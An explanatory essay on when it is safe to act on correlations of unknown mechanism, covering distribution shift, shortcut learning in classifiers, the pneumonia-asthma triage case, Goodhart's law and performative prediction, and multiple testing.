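# Acting on correlations whose mechanism is unknown: when it is safe, how it fails, and what machine learning shows

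## What it means to act on an unexplained correlation

An unexplained correlation is a regularity that people can observe and use without knowing what produces it. People rely on one when they take a drug that works for unknown reasons, follow a rule of thumb, or leave a decision to a neural network (a program that gets its behaviour from fitting examples instead of from rules written by a programmer). This often goes well, but sometimes the regularity stops holding, and they have no theory that would have let them predict the failure.

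In *Intellectual Debt* (2019), the law and technology scholar Jonathan Zittrain says that people who use an answer of this kind are in "intellectual debt" until the explanation comes, if it comes at all. The leading example in his 2022 handbook chapter version is aspirin. Chemists discovered it in 1897, by his dating, and an account of how it works followed in 1995. (The end date depends on how much detail one wants from an explanation, but the wait was about a century.) Drug discovery has long incurred this debt routinely. A laboratory tries new substances on mice, then tests in people whatever helps without obvious harm. Modafinil, which keeps people awake, was approved and came into wide use with a package leaflet that lists its mechanism as unknown.

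Zittrain does not think intellectual debt is bad in itself. He thinks only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked, though people still disagree about how much explanation medicine should demand. But he worries that machine learning now produces answers without theories in many fields, and that the gaps in those answers are hard to see until they cause a failure.

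Doctors who prescribed aspirin without knowing how it worked were in a fairly comfortable position, however, because they could give the drug and see the pain ease, so they knew that it worked. Many patterns that people find in data have weaker evidence behind them.

### Correlation, cause and mechanism

A correlation is any statistical association between two variables, meaning that when one changes, the other tends to change too. The relation need not be a straight line. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) gives the example of café terraces in Montréal, which fill up as the days get warmer. Once every table is taken, more warmth makes no difference.

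Some correlations exist because one variable affects the other. The usual test is an intervention, which means setting a variable rather than just observing it. If somebody changes X and Y changes as a result, X is a cause of Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes causes on this view as "handles" for manipulating effects. Philosophers have found many problems with it as a theory of what causation is, but statisticians and social scientists still favor it, and it works as a practical test.

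A mechanism consists of the parts and processes by which one thing brings about another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, arguably the first definition came from the philosopher Stuart Glennan, who in 1996 described a mechanism as a complex system that produces a behaviour through the interaction of its parts under causal laws. An intervention can therefore establish that aspirin relieves pain without revealing which parts are involved or how they interact.

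Other correlations are non-causal, meaning that neither variable affects the other. Chance can produce one, especially in a small sample. Bell and Wang give the example of a link between the phase of the moon and air pollution that disappears in a new sample. Correlations produced by a confounder, a third factor that influences both variables, are more durable. Epidemiologists at IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, describe this as an exposure and an outcome sharing a common cause.

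Bell and Wang's best example also involves the moon. Its phase affects both the tidal range (the difference between high and low water) and the brightness of the night. Tidal range and night-time brightness therefore correlate, although neither affects the other. An engineer who dammed a bay and flattened its tides would not dim the night. This relation is also nonlinear, because the range is large both at full moon, when nights are brightest, and at new moon, when they are darkest. The correlation is spurious by the statistician's definition, but it reflects a stable fact about the world, and someone with a light meter and no tide table could use it to predict the tides reasonably well.

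A non-causal correlation can still be useful, and it may continue to hold. Whether it does depends on what happens to the conditions around it.

### When conditions change

Statisticians describe conditions with a probability distribution, which gives how often each combination of an input X and an outcome Y occurs. A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to develop a rule or model and the data it is applied to. New cases are in-distribution if they come from the same conditions as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise.

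There are two ways to factor the joint distribution:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) · P(X) = P(X | Y) · P(Y)

P(Y | X) is the probability of the outcome given the input. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) classifies shifts by which factor of the joint distribution P(X, Y) changes while the other stays fixed.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), that leaves P(Y | X) unchanged. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same after dark, but the contrast and brightness of the images are unlike those in the training data.

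Alternatively, the outcomes can become more or less common, which is called label shift. P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of *Dive into Deep Learning*, illustrates this with diagnosis, where a disease can spread while its symptoms stay the same. Suppose 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy people have a symptom. If 1% of the population is sick, a person with the symptom has about an 8% chance of being sick. If 10% is sick, the chance is 50%, so a rule tuned to the old prevalence would badly underestimate the risk.

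The relation between input and outcome, P(Y | X), can also change, which is called concept shift. The textbook's example is the American soft drink, whose name varies by region, so a translation system tuned to one region picks the wrong word in another. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* rates this as perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, because P(Y | X) is what a predictive model estimates. Concept shift can also be impossible to detect from the inputs alone. If everyone started calling cats "dogs" and dogs "cats", pictures of the animals would look the same as before.

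Real cases usually involve more than one of these shifts. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) points out that a change in a hidden confounder that affects both inputs and outcomes can cause all of them at once. One of its examples is using household attributes to predict who receives food stamps, where each US state has its own eligibility rules. Which shift dominates also depends on the kind of data. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), input shifts dominate in image recognition because people label pictures fairly consistently across sources. In tables of records, the relation between inputs and outcomes tends to change because the tables leave out variables that matter.

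### Two senses of "spurious"

The word "spurious" now has two meanings, and writers switch between them. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that isn't causal, but in machine learning it is more often one that stops holding when conditions change. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses both meanings within two pages. Its abstract calls features spurious because they tend to change with shifts in real-world data, while its definition opens with the statistician's warning that correlation does not imply causation.

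Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, distinguishes the two readings as "non-causal" and "non-robust", and shows how they relate with an example in which both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with praise in a collection of reviews. In the review "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" usually does not. "Pizza" has no effect on the verdict, and it correlates with praise only because these reviewers happen to like pizza.

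The correlation between "pizza" and praise can reverse from one town to another. In a simplified version of Eisenstein's model, half the reviews are about pizza and half are about sushi, and a number α between −1 and 1 describes local taste. The share of pizza reviews that are positive is (1 + α)/2. In a town where α is 0.6, that share is 80%, and a classifier that treats "pizza" as a sign of praise does well. In a town where α is −0.6, the share is 20%, and the same classifier does worse than random guessing.

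The usual argument for treating the two senses as one is that complicated systems consist of partly independent pieces, and a change of setting tends to disturb only a few of them. Frequencies, such as how many people like pizza, change more readily than the meaning of "amazing". This is a decent reason to suspect non-causal correlations in general, but it describes only a tendency. The correlation between tides and moonlit nights is non-causal but robust. Conversely, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, observe that "amazing" does express approval but still misleads a model when the sentence is sarcastic or contains a "not".

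*A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) describes the option of defining a correlation as causal if it holds in both training and testing, and as spurious if it does not. This definition is workable for prediction, but it would also classify the tides as a cause of moonlight, because the two are reliably correlated.

Separate names are less confusing. "Non-causal correlation" covers the statistician's sense of "spurious". A "spurious pattern" is a correlation that is present in the data at hand but fails in the conditions where someone means to use it. A "shortcut" is a spurious pattern that a trained model relies on instead of what its makers intended it to use.

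### What researchers object to

Bell and Wang studied what machine-learning researchers mean when they call a correlation spurious. They searched Semantic Scholar, an index of academic papers, for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and kept the 713 works that had at least one citation and a free PDF. They drew 200 of these at random and discarded low-quality preprints and irrelevant papers, such as those about "shortcut connections" between neural network layers. They added 16 much-cited works from the bibliographies to the 49 that remained. Both researchers coded these 65 papers independently, compared their results, and identified four grounds for objecting to a correlation. With a research assistant, they then went through the remaining 513 search results, coded another 222 papers, and found that the same four grounds covered those too.

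| Ground | Correlations a model should use | Papers | Share of 287 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | Those that hold on unseen data | 126 | 44% |
| Relevance | Those that bear on the task | 104 | 36% |
| Harmfulness | Those that do no social or ethical harm | 80 | 28% |
| Human-likeness | Those a person would use for the same task | 53 | 18% |
| Causal definition | Those that are causal | 12 | 4% |

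The shares add up to more than 100% because one paper can invoke several grounds. Researchers often use the word loosely, so Bell and Wang had to infer its meaning from the reasons each paper gave for caring. The exact percentages would probably change if other people classified the papers. But the 4% is unlikely to change much, which means that hardly anyone in this literature uses the definition found in statistics books.

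### The cow on the beach

The standard example in the field is a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert. Ordinary training minimises a model's average error on the pooled training data, and a network can get that error very low by sorting green pictures from beige ones. Such a network would probably mistake a cow on a sandy beach for a camel.

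Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, offered the cow-and-camel example as a thought experiment. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) later described it as a network that Beery and colleagues had trained. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona instead ran a few pictures of cows, and none of camels, through a commercial image-tagging service. The service recognised the cow in an alpine pasture, but of two cows by the sea, it missed one and labelled the other only "mammal".

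Researchers tested an image classifier on pictures from camera traps, motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild, at 20 sites in the American Southwest. The classifier was trained on images from ten of the sites. It got 19% of new images wrong at those same sites and 41% wrong at sites not used in training. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the error rates to 8% and 20%. The rate at new sites was still more than double, so the background cannot fully explain the gap.

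Arjovsky and colleagues add a useful detail to the thought experiment. Suppose cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. The link is strong in both countries, but it varies, which suggests that grass is not part of what makes something a cow. Pooling the two collections hides this variation. A relationship that stays the same across settings is called invariant, and the relationship between cows and their shape is more likely to be invariant than the one between cows and the colour of the ground.

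If we judge by generalizability, whether the grass is a spurious pattern depends on where the classifier will be used. If it only has to sort the archive of a farm where the cows always stand on grass and the camels never do, green is a good signal. Bell and Wang complain that researchers rarely specify under which new conditions a correlation should hold. No correlation holds under every conceivable condition, because some of those conditions would break it.

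Relevance is harder to judge than it looks, because it depends on the task. Grass is not part of a cow, so it is irrelevant to naming the animal, but it would be highly relevant to somebody mapping grazing land. Bell and Wang discuss a picture from the "tench" category of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. It shows a person proudly holding up a fish. If "tench" is the only label available, only the fish matters, but for anyone asking what is going on in the picture, the angler matters at least as much.

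People mostly recognise a cow by its shape, so a classifier that relies on the background does not reason much like a person. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for this kind of error, acknowledges that people use context too. A walker who sees a brown blur on a distant pasture is right to guess "cow". The benchmark counts reliance on context as an error when the background alone is enough to produce the answer, with no cow in the picture. Developers also build many systems in the hope of beating human judgement, and for those a resemblance to human reasoning may not be worth much.

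The harm from relying on a correlation depends on how it is used. Mislabelling a cow in a holiday album does no harm. But if a government relied on the same correlation between cows and grass to count cows in aerial photographs, and paid drought relief per cow, the herders on the driest land would lose the most, because their animals stand on bare sand. Bell and Wang also give a real case, in which the correlation is stable and using it causes the harm. Much online abuse targets minority groups, so mentions of those groups correlate with abuse. A filter that relies on this correlation flags neutral uses of words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and will keep doing so for as long as the correlation holds.

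## Settling what the correlation will be used for

Anyone who means to rely on an unexplained correlation should decide early what it is for, because a correlation that is excellent for forecasting can be useless or even harmful as a basis for action. A forecaster only needs to know what tends to go with what. Someone who wants to change one thing by changing another also needs to know whether the first affects the second. Someone who builds the correlation into a rule, such as a credit score or a test for benefits, has to consider how people will respond when they find out about the rule.

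### Umbrellas and rain dances

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) describes two policymakers facing different decisions about rain. One faces a drought and is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance, which is worth the money only if dancing causes rain. The other has seen clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella, which is worth carrying if rain is likely enough, whatever causes it.

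Statisticians use different notation for the probabilities that the two policymakers need. P(Y | X) is the probability of Y when X happens to have a certain value, while P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y when somebody sets X to that value. For the dammed bay, P(brightness | tidal range) varies with the range, but P(brightness | do(tidal range)) equals P(brightness).

If Z stands for all the confounders, the two quantities differ only in how they weight the values of Z:

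P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, Z) · P(Z | X)

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z) · P(Z)

The weights in the first sum depend on X because seeing X is evidence about Z, whereas the second sum uses the ordinary frequencies of Z because setting X is not. When a correlation is unexplained, nobody has a full list of the confounders, so nobody can calculate the second sum from records alone. An experiment that sets X at random makes it possible to estimate the effect of setting X without that list.

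Kleinberg and colleagues also show where prediction and causation enter a decision. Let X₀ be the policymaker's action, Y the outcome and π(X₀, Y) the payoff. Then

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) · (∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct payoff from the action. An umbrella's direct payoff depends on whether it rains, so estimating it requires a prediction of Y. The factor ∂Y/∂X₀ is the effect of the action on the outcome, and estimating it requires causal knowledge. This factor is zero for umbrellas because they don't affect the weather. If nobody enjoys the dancing itself, a rain dance has no direct payoff, and its value depends entirely on whether it causes rain.

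Kleinberg and colleagues' real example of an umbrella problem is hip and knee replacement. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so a patient who dies soon afterwards doesn't benefit. They took 98,090 patients on Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, who had a joint replaced in 2010. They fitted a model to two thirds of these patients, using 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims, and tested it on the rest. Between one and twelve months after surgery, 4.2% of the patients died. Among the 1% whom the model rated riskiest, 43.5% died in that period. The model contains no account of why these patients die, but it doesn't need one to identify patients who are unlikely to live long enough to benefit from surgery.

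To keep this a pure prediction problem, the researchers left out deaths in the first month, because the surgery itself may have caused those. They also checked whether the riskiest patients had more to gain from a new joint, using signs such as earlier visits to a doctor for joint pain, and found no significant difference. They estimated that giving the riskiest tenth of operations to other eligible patients would avert about 10,500 futile operations a year across Medicare, but would also delay surgery for some 38,500 patients who would have lived. The weakest part of this estimate is probably the choice of substitutes, who had not had the operation, perhaps because a surgeon had seen something that never appears in an insurance claim.

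Correlations are a much less reliable guide in rain-dance problems. The essay *Why Correlation Usually ≠ Causation* cites a 1987 comparison by Fraker and Maynard, who checked statistical estimates of the effects of government job programmes against the results of randomised trials. For one programme, none of the 12 estimates came reasonably close to the trial result, and for another, 4 of 12 did. The essay suggests that two variables in a large web of causes can be connected by many indirect routes, while few routes run directly from something people can change to something they want. Its author admits to having no proof of this, and two job programmes are weak evidence for a general success rate. Still, the explanation fits the common experience that acting on promising correlations brings disappointing results.

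### Asthma and pneumonia

The standard case of a true prediction that would have made a dangerous policy comes from American hospitals. In the mid-1990s a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), tell the story. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler model that adds up weighted factors. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5.)

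The project also tried a system that produced readable if-then rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that asthmatics also tend to seek treatment sooner.

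A triage rule based on this pattern would have sent asthmatics home and so taken away the care that kept them alive. The models estimated P(death | asthma), but a doctor deciding on admission needs P(death | asthma, do(treat at home)). Some invented numbers show how far apart these can be. Suppose that 5% of asthmatics with pneumonia die if they get intensive care and 30% die at home, and that 96% of them get intensive care. The share who die in the records is then

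0.96 × 5% + 0.04 × 30% = 6%

In one of the project's datasets, about 11% of all patients died, so an asthmatic with a predicted risk of 6% looks like a good candidate for going home. If a hospital sends all these asthmatics home, 30% of them will die. The mistake is easy to miss partly because the hospital is intervening on treatment, not asthma, and the model may not even have treatment as an input.

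The team knew several ways to correct the networks for asthma, such as retraining them without asthmatic patients. They rejected the networks anyway because nobody could read them to find out what else needed correcting. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received aggressive treatment, and the networks might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The team used logistic regression instead. It had also picked up the asthma pattern, but they could correct that by changing a single weight.

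Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the project's dataset of 14,199 patients with a newer kind of model. It adds up separate curves, one for each factor and a few for pairs of factors, and a doctor can inspect or redraw each one. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. The researchers suspected that earlier and more aggressive care was again the cause, but they had not confirmed it. So the 1990s team seems to have been right to worry about patterns it couldn't see.

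The asthma pattern is still correct. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later conference abstract, points out that an insurer could properly use it to set premiums and reserves, because the insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they actually get. But the forecast would stay accurate only while hospitals kept rushing asthmatics to intensive care, so adopting the triage rule would make it wrong too.

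### When people respond to the rule

In the pneumonia case, a change in treatment would have broken the correlation even if the patients had behaved the same way. But people often change their behavior once someone starts using a correlation to govern them.

The British economist Charles Goodhart gave the best-known statement of this. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Of the several ways to measure money, each country tended to choose the one that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. According to Goodhart's encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law*, the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures chosen as targets. Some disappointment was likely anyway, since the steadiest of several past records is usually partly the result of luck. At a conference in Sydney he proposed,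 half as a joke, the law that any observed statistical regularity tends to collapse when people put pressure on it to control something. The catchier version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

Goodhart describes his law as a throwaway line based on limited observation. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several kinds of failure that the law covers, and some can happen without anyone cheating. For example, if children in homes full of books read well because their parents read to them, a charity that ships books to other homes will increase the number of books there but may do little for reading.

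The American economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), supplied a theory for one important version. Economists had found that output tended to be higher when inflation was higher, and many thought a government could buy lasting prosperity with lasting inflation. Lucas explained the correlation by supposing that a seller who sees the price of his goods rise cannot tell whether his own goods have become more valuable or all prices are going up. Sellers therefore produce more when inflation is higher than they expected. Roughly,

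output = normal output + b · (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose everyone expects inflation of 2%, and each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output by b percent above normal, where b is 0.5. In a year when inflation is 4%, output is 1% above normal. As long as expectations stay at 2%, the data will show a reliable link between inflation and output. If the government then makes 4% inflation permanent, people come to expect it, unexpected inflation falls to zero and the extra output disappears. The slope b can also change. When the general price level becomes more volatile, sellers attribute more of any price rise to inflation and increase output less in response, so b falls.

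Economists call this the Lucas critique. Lucas accepted that the big economic models of his day forecast well in the short term. But he argued that this success gave no evidence about what would happen under a different policy, because people's decision rules, which the models had captured, would change along with the policy. He thought economists could still forecast the effects of policies that followed stable and well-understood rules, since people would know what they were responding to. He concluded that governments have to tell citizens what their policies will be if they want to predict how citizens will react.

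Disclosing how a score is calculated can make it less reliable if people can tamper with it. Colombia used a poverty score, based on household interviews, to decide who qualified for welfare programmes. Camacho and Conover's *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011) found a sharp break in the distribution of scores exactly at the eligibility cutoff, which appeared when local officials received the formula. The break was larger where the race for mayor was closer, which suggests that politicians, as well as poor households, manipulated scores. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a similar example, in which bank customers rearrange their finances to suit a credit model until the model no longer works.

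Another defence, besides keeping the formula secret, is to choose rules that still work after people adjust to them. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) does this by estimating how hard it is for people to change each behaviour that a rule might use. In a large field experiment in Kenya, the resulting rules did better than ones from ordinary machine learning. It is sensible to give a signal that is easy to fake less weight than its past correlation suggests.

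### Predictions that change what they predict

Even if the formula is secret and customers are honest, a prediction can change the outcome it predicts. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change what people did and so invalidate itself. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) defines "performativity" as any influence that a prediction has on its target. A video service that expects a visitor to like a clip will display it prominently, which makes a click more likely. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be empty, drivers tend to take that road and fill it.

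*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) says that this happens whenever a model's prediction concerns people. That seems too broad, since a forecast that nobody sees or acts on changes nothing, but it is reasonable to assume it of any prediction used in decisions.

Morgenstern was too pessimistic in one respect, because a public forecast can come true even though people react to it. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed this in 1954, as did Herbert Simon separately. Let R(ŷ) be the outcome after someone publishes the forecast ŷ, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. If R is continuous, at least one forecast comes true, meaning that R(ŷ) = ŷ. Suppose the share of drivers who take a certain road is R(ŷ) = 0.8 − 0.6ŷ. A forecast of 0.2 attracts drivers and the true share is 0.68, but a forecast of 0.5 leads to a share of exactly 0.5.

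Perdomo and colleagues brought this idea into machine learning in 2020 under the name "performative prediction". Let θ stand for the settings of a model, D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from putting the model to use, and Risk(θ, D) for its average error on data from D. A model θ* is performatively stable, or a stable point, if

θ* minimises Risk(θ, D(θ*)) over all θ

A model is stable if, after it has gone into use and people have reacted to it, no other model would fit the new data better. Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining their models. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if people react weakly enough to changes in the model and the way error is measured meets some technical conditions.

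Whether the traffic service's forecasts settle down depends on how strongly drivers react to them. If the service starts with 0.2 and always publishes the last share it observed, its next four forecasts will be 0.68, 0.39, 0.56 and 0.46, which approach 0.5. If drivers reacted twice as strongly, so that R(ŷ) = 1.1 − 1.2ŷ, the forecasts would overshoot 0.5 by more each time.

A stable point can still be a bad outcome. Suppose a bank sets interest rates based on the default rate it expects, and high interest itself drives borrowers into default. The bank might predict a default rate of 30%, charge accordingly and see 30% default. Had it predicted 10% and charged less, 10% would have defaulted. Both forecasts are stable, and a bank that predicts 30% will see no reason in its records to doubt its forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. Miller,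 Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, stress that a stable model can also be far from the best one by its own measure of error. The bank's expected squared error is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 with the 30% forecast and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 with the 10% forecast.

Accuracy after launch is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that a model can get a low error rate by learning how people behave or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

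### What actuaries accept

Actuaries may price insurance using correlations they cannot explain. The American standard for classifying risks, adopted in 2005, calls for characteristics that correlate with expected costs but does not require actuaries to establish cause and effect. The American Academy of Actuaries' *An Actuarial View of Correlation and Causation* (2022) defends this position. Insurers have no randomized trials of these characteristics, and the Academy doubts that anyone could strictly prove causation even for a factor as familiar as driving experience. A legal requirement to prove it might rule out predictive models. A 2021 Colorado bill would have made insurers show that outside data and algorithms had a direct causal link to losses, but legislators removed that clause before the bill became law.

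The Academy also warns that a causal standard might eliminate discounts for taking a driver's education course, which reward low-risk behaviour. This is an odd example, because the discount would pass a causal test if the course makes people drive better. If it doesn't, the discount may still help the insurer identify careful drivers, but it only encourages people to take the course.

State insurance regulators have settled on a standard between correlation and proof. Their national association recommends asking insurers for a "rational explanation", a plausible account of why a factor should go with losses that a layperson can follow. An insurer that used local murder rates to predict wind damage would have to explain why the two are related. This probably rules out the most implausible patterns. But the American Academy of Actuaries concedes that such explanations are open to subjective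 interpretation, and people are good at inventing plausible stories for correlations they have already found.

A serious objection to pricing insurance on correlations is that even a perfectly accurate price can be unfair, however long the correlation lasts. Postcode, income, education and occupation look neutral but correlate with race and other legally protected characteristics, so prices based on them can disadvantage some groups. Leaving race out of the model doesn't prevent this, and insurers have trouble checking for it because they don't typically collect data on these characteristics. The Academy gives the example of an Amazon hiring program that had no information on applicants' sex but marked women down for wording on their résumés, such as the names of women's colleges.

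Critics can also object that a correlation without a known cause may not last. *Generalisability, prediction, and causation*, a statistician's blog post, discusses American insurers that seek customers with good credit scores. Age, income, place of residence and general caution plausibly affect both the score and the number of claims, though a good score doesn't itself make anyone drive safely. The post argues that users of a correlation needn't know the reasons behind it but should care that there are some, unless their data are a random sample of the cases they will apply it to. That seems about right for pricing, although a driver who learns of the link can improve his credit score without driving any better. An insurer can usually correct a mistaken rating factor when policies come up for renewal, but a hospital has no similar chance to correct the mistake of sending the wrong patients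 home.

### How sure one has to be

This difference in stakes can go into a simple rule. Suppose that the correlation holds in use with probability q. Acting on it gains G if it holds and loses L if it fails, both compared with not acting. Acting is worthwhile on average if

qG − (1 − q)L > 0

which rearranges to

q > L / (G + L)

If the possible gain and loss are equal, the correlation only needs to be more than 50% likely to hold. If G = 1 and L = 9, the threshold is 9/10, so a correlation that is 80% likely to hold is not reliable enough to act on.

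The probability q depends on how the correlation is used. With the same data, q for the asthma pattern might be close to 1 for an insurer's forecast and close to 0 for triage. Estimating q for a new setting is hard, and the rule doesn't improve the estimate, but a rough guess may be enough when the threshold is as low as 10% or as high as 99%. The rule also relies on gains and losses averaging out, which is a poor assumption if a failure would be ruinous or would harm people who get none of the benefit.

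It is often easier to lower L than to raise q. Suppose that with G = 1 and L = 9 the decision-maker first tries the correlation on 5% of cases, expands if it works and stops if it doesn't. If it holds, the gain is still close to 1, apart from some delay. If it fails, the loss is 5% of 9, or 0.45. The threshold drops to

0.45 / (1 + 0.45) ≈ 0.31

and the correlation that was 80% likely to hold is now well worth trying.

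The trial lowers the threshold because the decision-maker can stop after a failure and expand after a success. A permanent scheme for 5% of cases would have a gain of 0.05 and a loss of 0.45, so its threshold would still be 90%. The trial must therefore be able to detect failure. If it has only a 90% chance of doing so, then in the bad case there is a 10% chance of going on to lose the remaining 8.55. The expected loss in that case rises to 0.45 + 0.855 = 1.305, and the threshold rises to about 57%. Monitoring after the full launch can offset some of this increase.

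Stopping a trial also doesn't help the people it has already harmed, so a hospital could not have justified testing the asthma rule by sending a few asthmatics home. And a small trial is a poor test of how people will respond to a rule. Few borrowers will rearrange their finances for a score that affects one loan in twenty, and the break in Colombia's poverty scores appeared only after officials had the formula. If people have reason to game a rule, a successful trial should raise q by less than its results alone would suggest.

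## Checking that the correlation is real

It is worth checking that a correlation is real before estimating how likely it is to last. Some patterns come from how people searched the data and usually vanish in a new sample. Others come from how people collected or processed the data, and these can turn up in sample after sample without meaning what they seem to mean.

### Searching through many candidates

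In all 16 US presidential elections from 1940 to 2000, the president's party kept the White House if the Washington Redskins, a football team, had won a particular earlier game, and lost it if they hadn't. Guessing by coin flip would match 16 results in a row about once in 65,536 tries. But sports produce many statistics, and someone who checks enough of them against elections will eventually find a perfect match. The Elias Sports Bureau, a statistics firm, noticed this pattern in 2000. The pattern failed in three of the next four elections.

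Suppose an analyst tests 10,000 possible predictors of some outcome, and 100 of them really do predict it. The test has a false-positive rate of 5%, meaning that 5% of the useless predictors pass, and a power of 80%, meaning that 80% of the real ones pass. Then

true findings = 100 × 0.80 = 80

false findings = 9,900 × 0.05 = 495

Only 80 of the 575 findings, about 14%, are real. The 5% is the share of useless predictors that pass, and 5% of the 9,900 useless predictors is 495 false findings.

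If the analyst retests the 575 findings on an independent sample, about 64 of the real ones and 25 of the false ones will pass, so 72% of those that pass are real. Each time a predictor passes a test, the odds that it is real are multiplied by 0.80/0.05 = 16, rising from 1:99 before testing to 16:99 after the first test and 256:99 after the second.

An analyst who has no second sample can set a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient and limits the expected share of findings that are false, here to 10%. The table compares these options, assuming that the real predictors are all equally strong and that the test statistics follow a normal distribution.

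| Procedure | Real predictors kept | False ones kept | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample, 5% threshold | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Passing again in a second sample | 64 | 25 | 72% |
| Passing again in a third sample | 51 | 1 | 98% |
| One sample, Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% | 18 | 2 | 90% |
| One sample, Bonferroni | 4 | 0.05 | 99% |

A strict threshold such as Bonferroni removes nearly all the false findings but also loses 96 of the 100 real predictors. Checking the findings in a second sample keeps many more of the real predictors but requires more data.

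The analyst may not know how many candidates there were. The count should include every predictor, definition and subgroup that somebody tried and dropped, and few people keep a record of those. A fresh sample is useful partly because testing on it doesn't require this count. But if the analyst adjusts the predictor after seeing the results, the new version needs another fresh sample, because the first one has now been used in the search.

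The second sample must also be large enough. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, re-examined a model for predicting civil wars whose test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war. Its AUC was 0.85, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95, and the model was not significantly better than any of the four it was supposed to beat.

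### Can enough data replace theory?

Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired* magazine, argued in *The End of Theory* (2008) that huge datasets were making the scientific method obsolete. He wrote that scientists could stop building models and let algorithms find the patterns, because "with enough data, the numbers speak for themselves." One of his examples was Google's search engine, which ranked pages by the links to them without any theory of why one page was better than another. Another was the biologist Craig Venter, who sequenced DNA from seawater and found thousands of unknown species but could say almost nothing about how they looked or lived.

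Calude and Longo (2016), in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, replied with a theorem of van der Waerden, which guarantees that any long enough string of digits contains the same digit at evenly spaced positions. The string 01100110 has no three equal digits that are evenly spaced. Adding a 0 puts zeros at positions 1, 5 and 9, and adding a 1 puts ones at positions 3, 6 and 9. All 512 binary strings of length nine contain such a pattern. For any pattern length and any number of different digits, every long enough string contains such a pattern, even if its digits are random.

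They also used Ramsey's theorem, which covers relations between things. Any six people at a party include three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. More generally, suppose somebody sorts every pair of records in a database into a fixed number of categories, by any rule. For any group size one chooses, a large enough database must contain a group of that size in which every pair falls into the same category. The same holds for triples and larger sets.

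So large databases must contain regularities that come only from their size. Calude and Longo define a correlation as spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database, and show that almost all long strings are random, meaning that no program can shorten them much. For example, fewer than one in 10⁸² binary strings of 2,048 digits can be compressed by 13.6%. They conclude that the overwhelming majority of correlations are spurious.

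The theorems are correct, but this conclusion seems too strong. The count treats every possible string as equally likely, but real databases record a world with a lot of structure. This is why real files can often be compressed, while typical strings can't be compressed much. The definition is also awkward, because any finite pattern can appear in random data by chance, including one that is real elsewhere.

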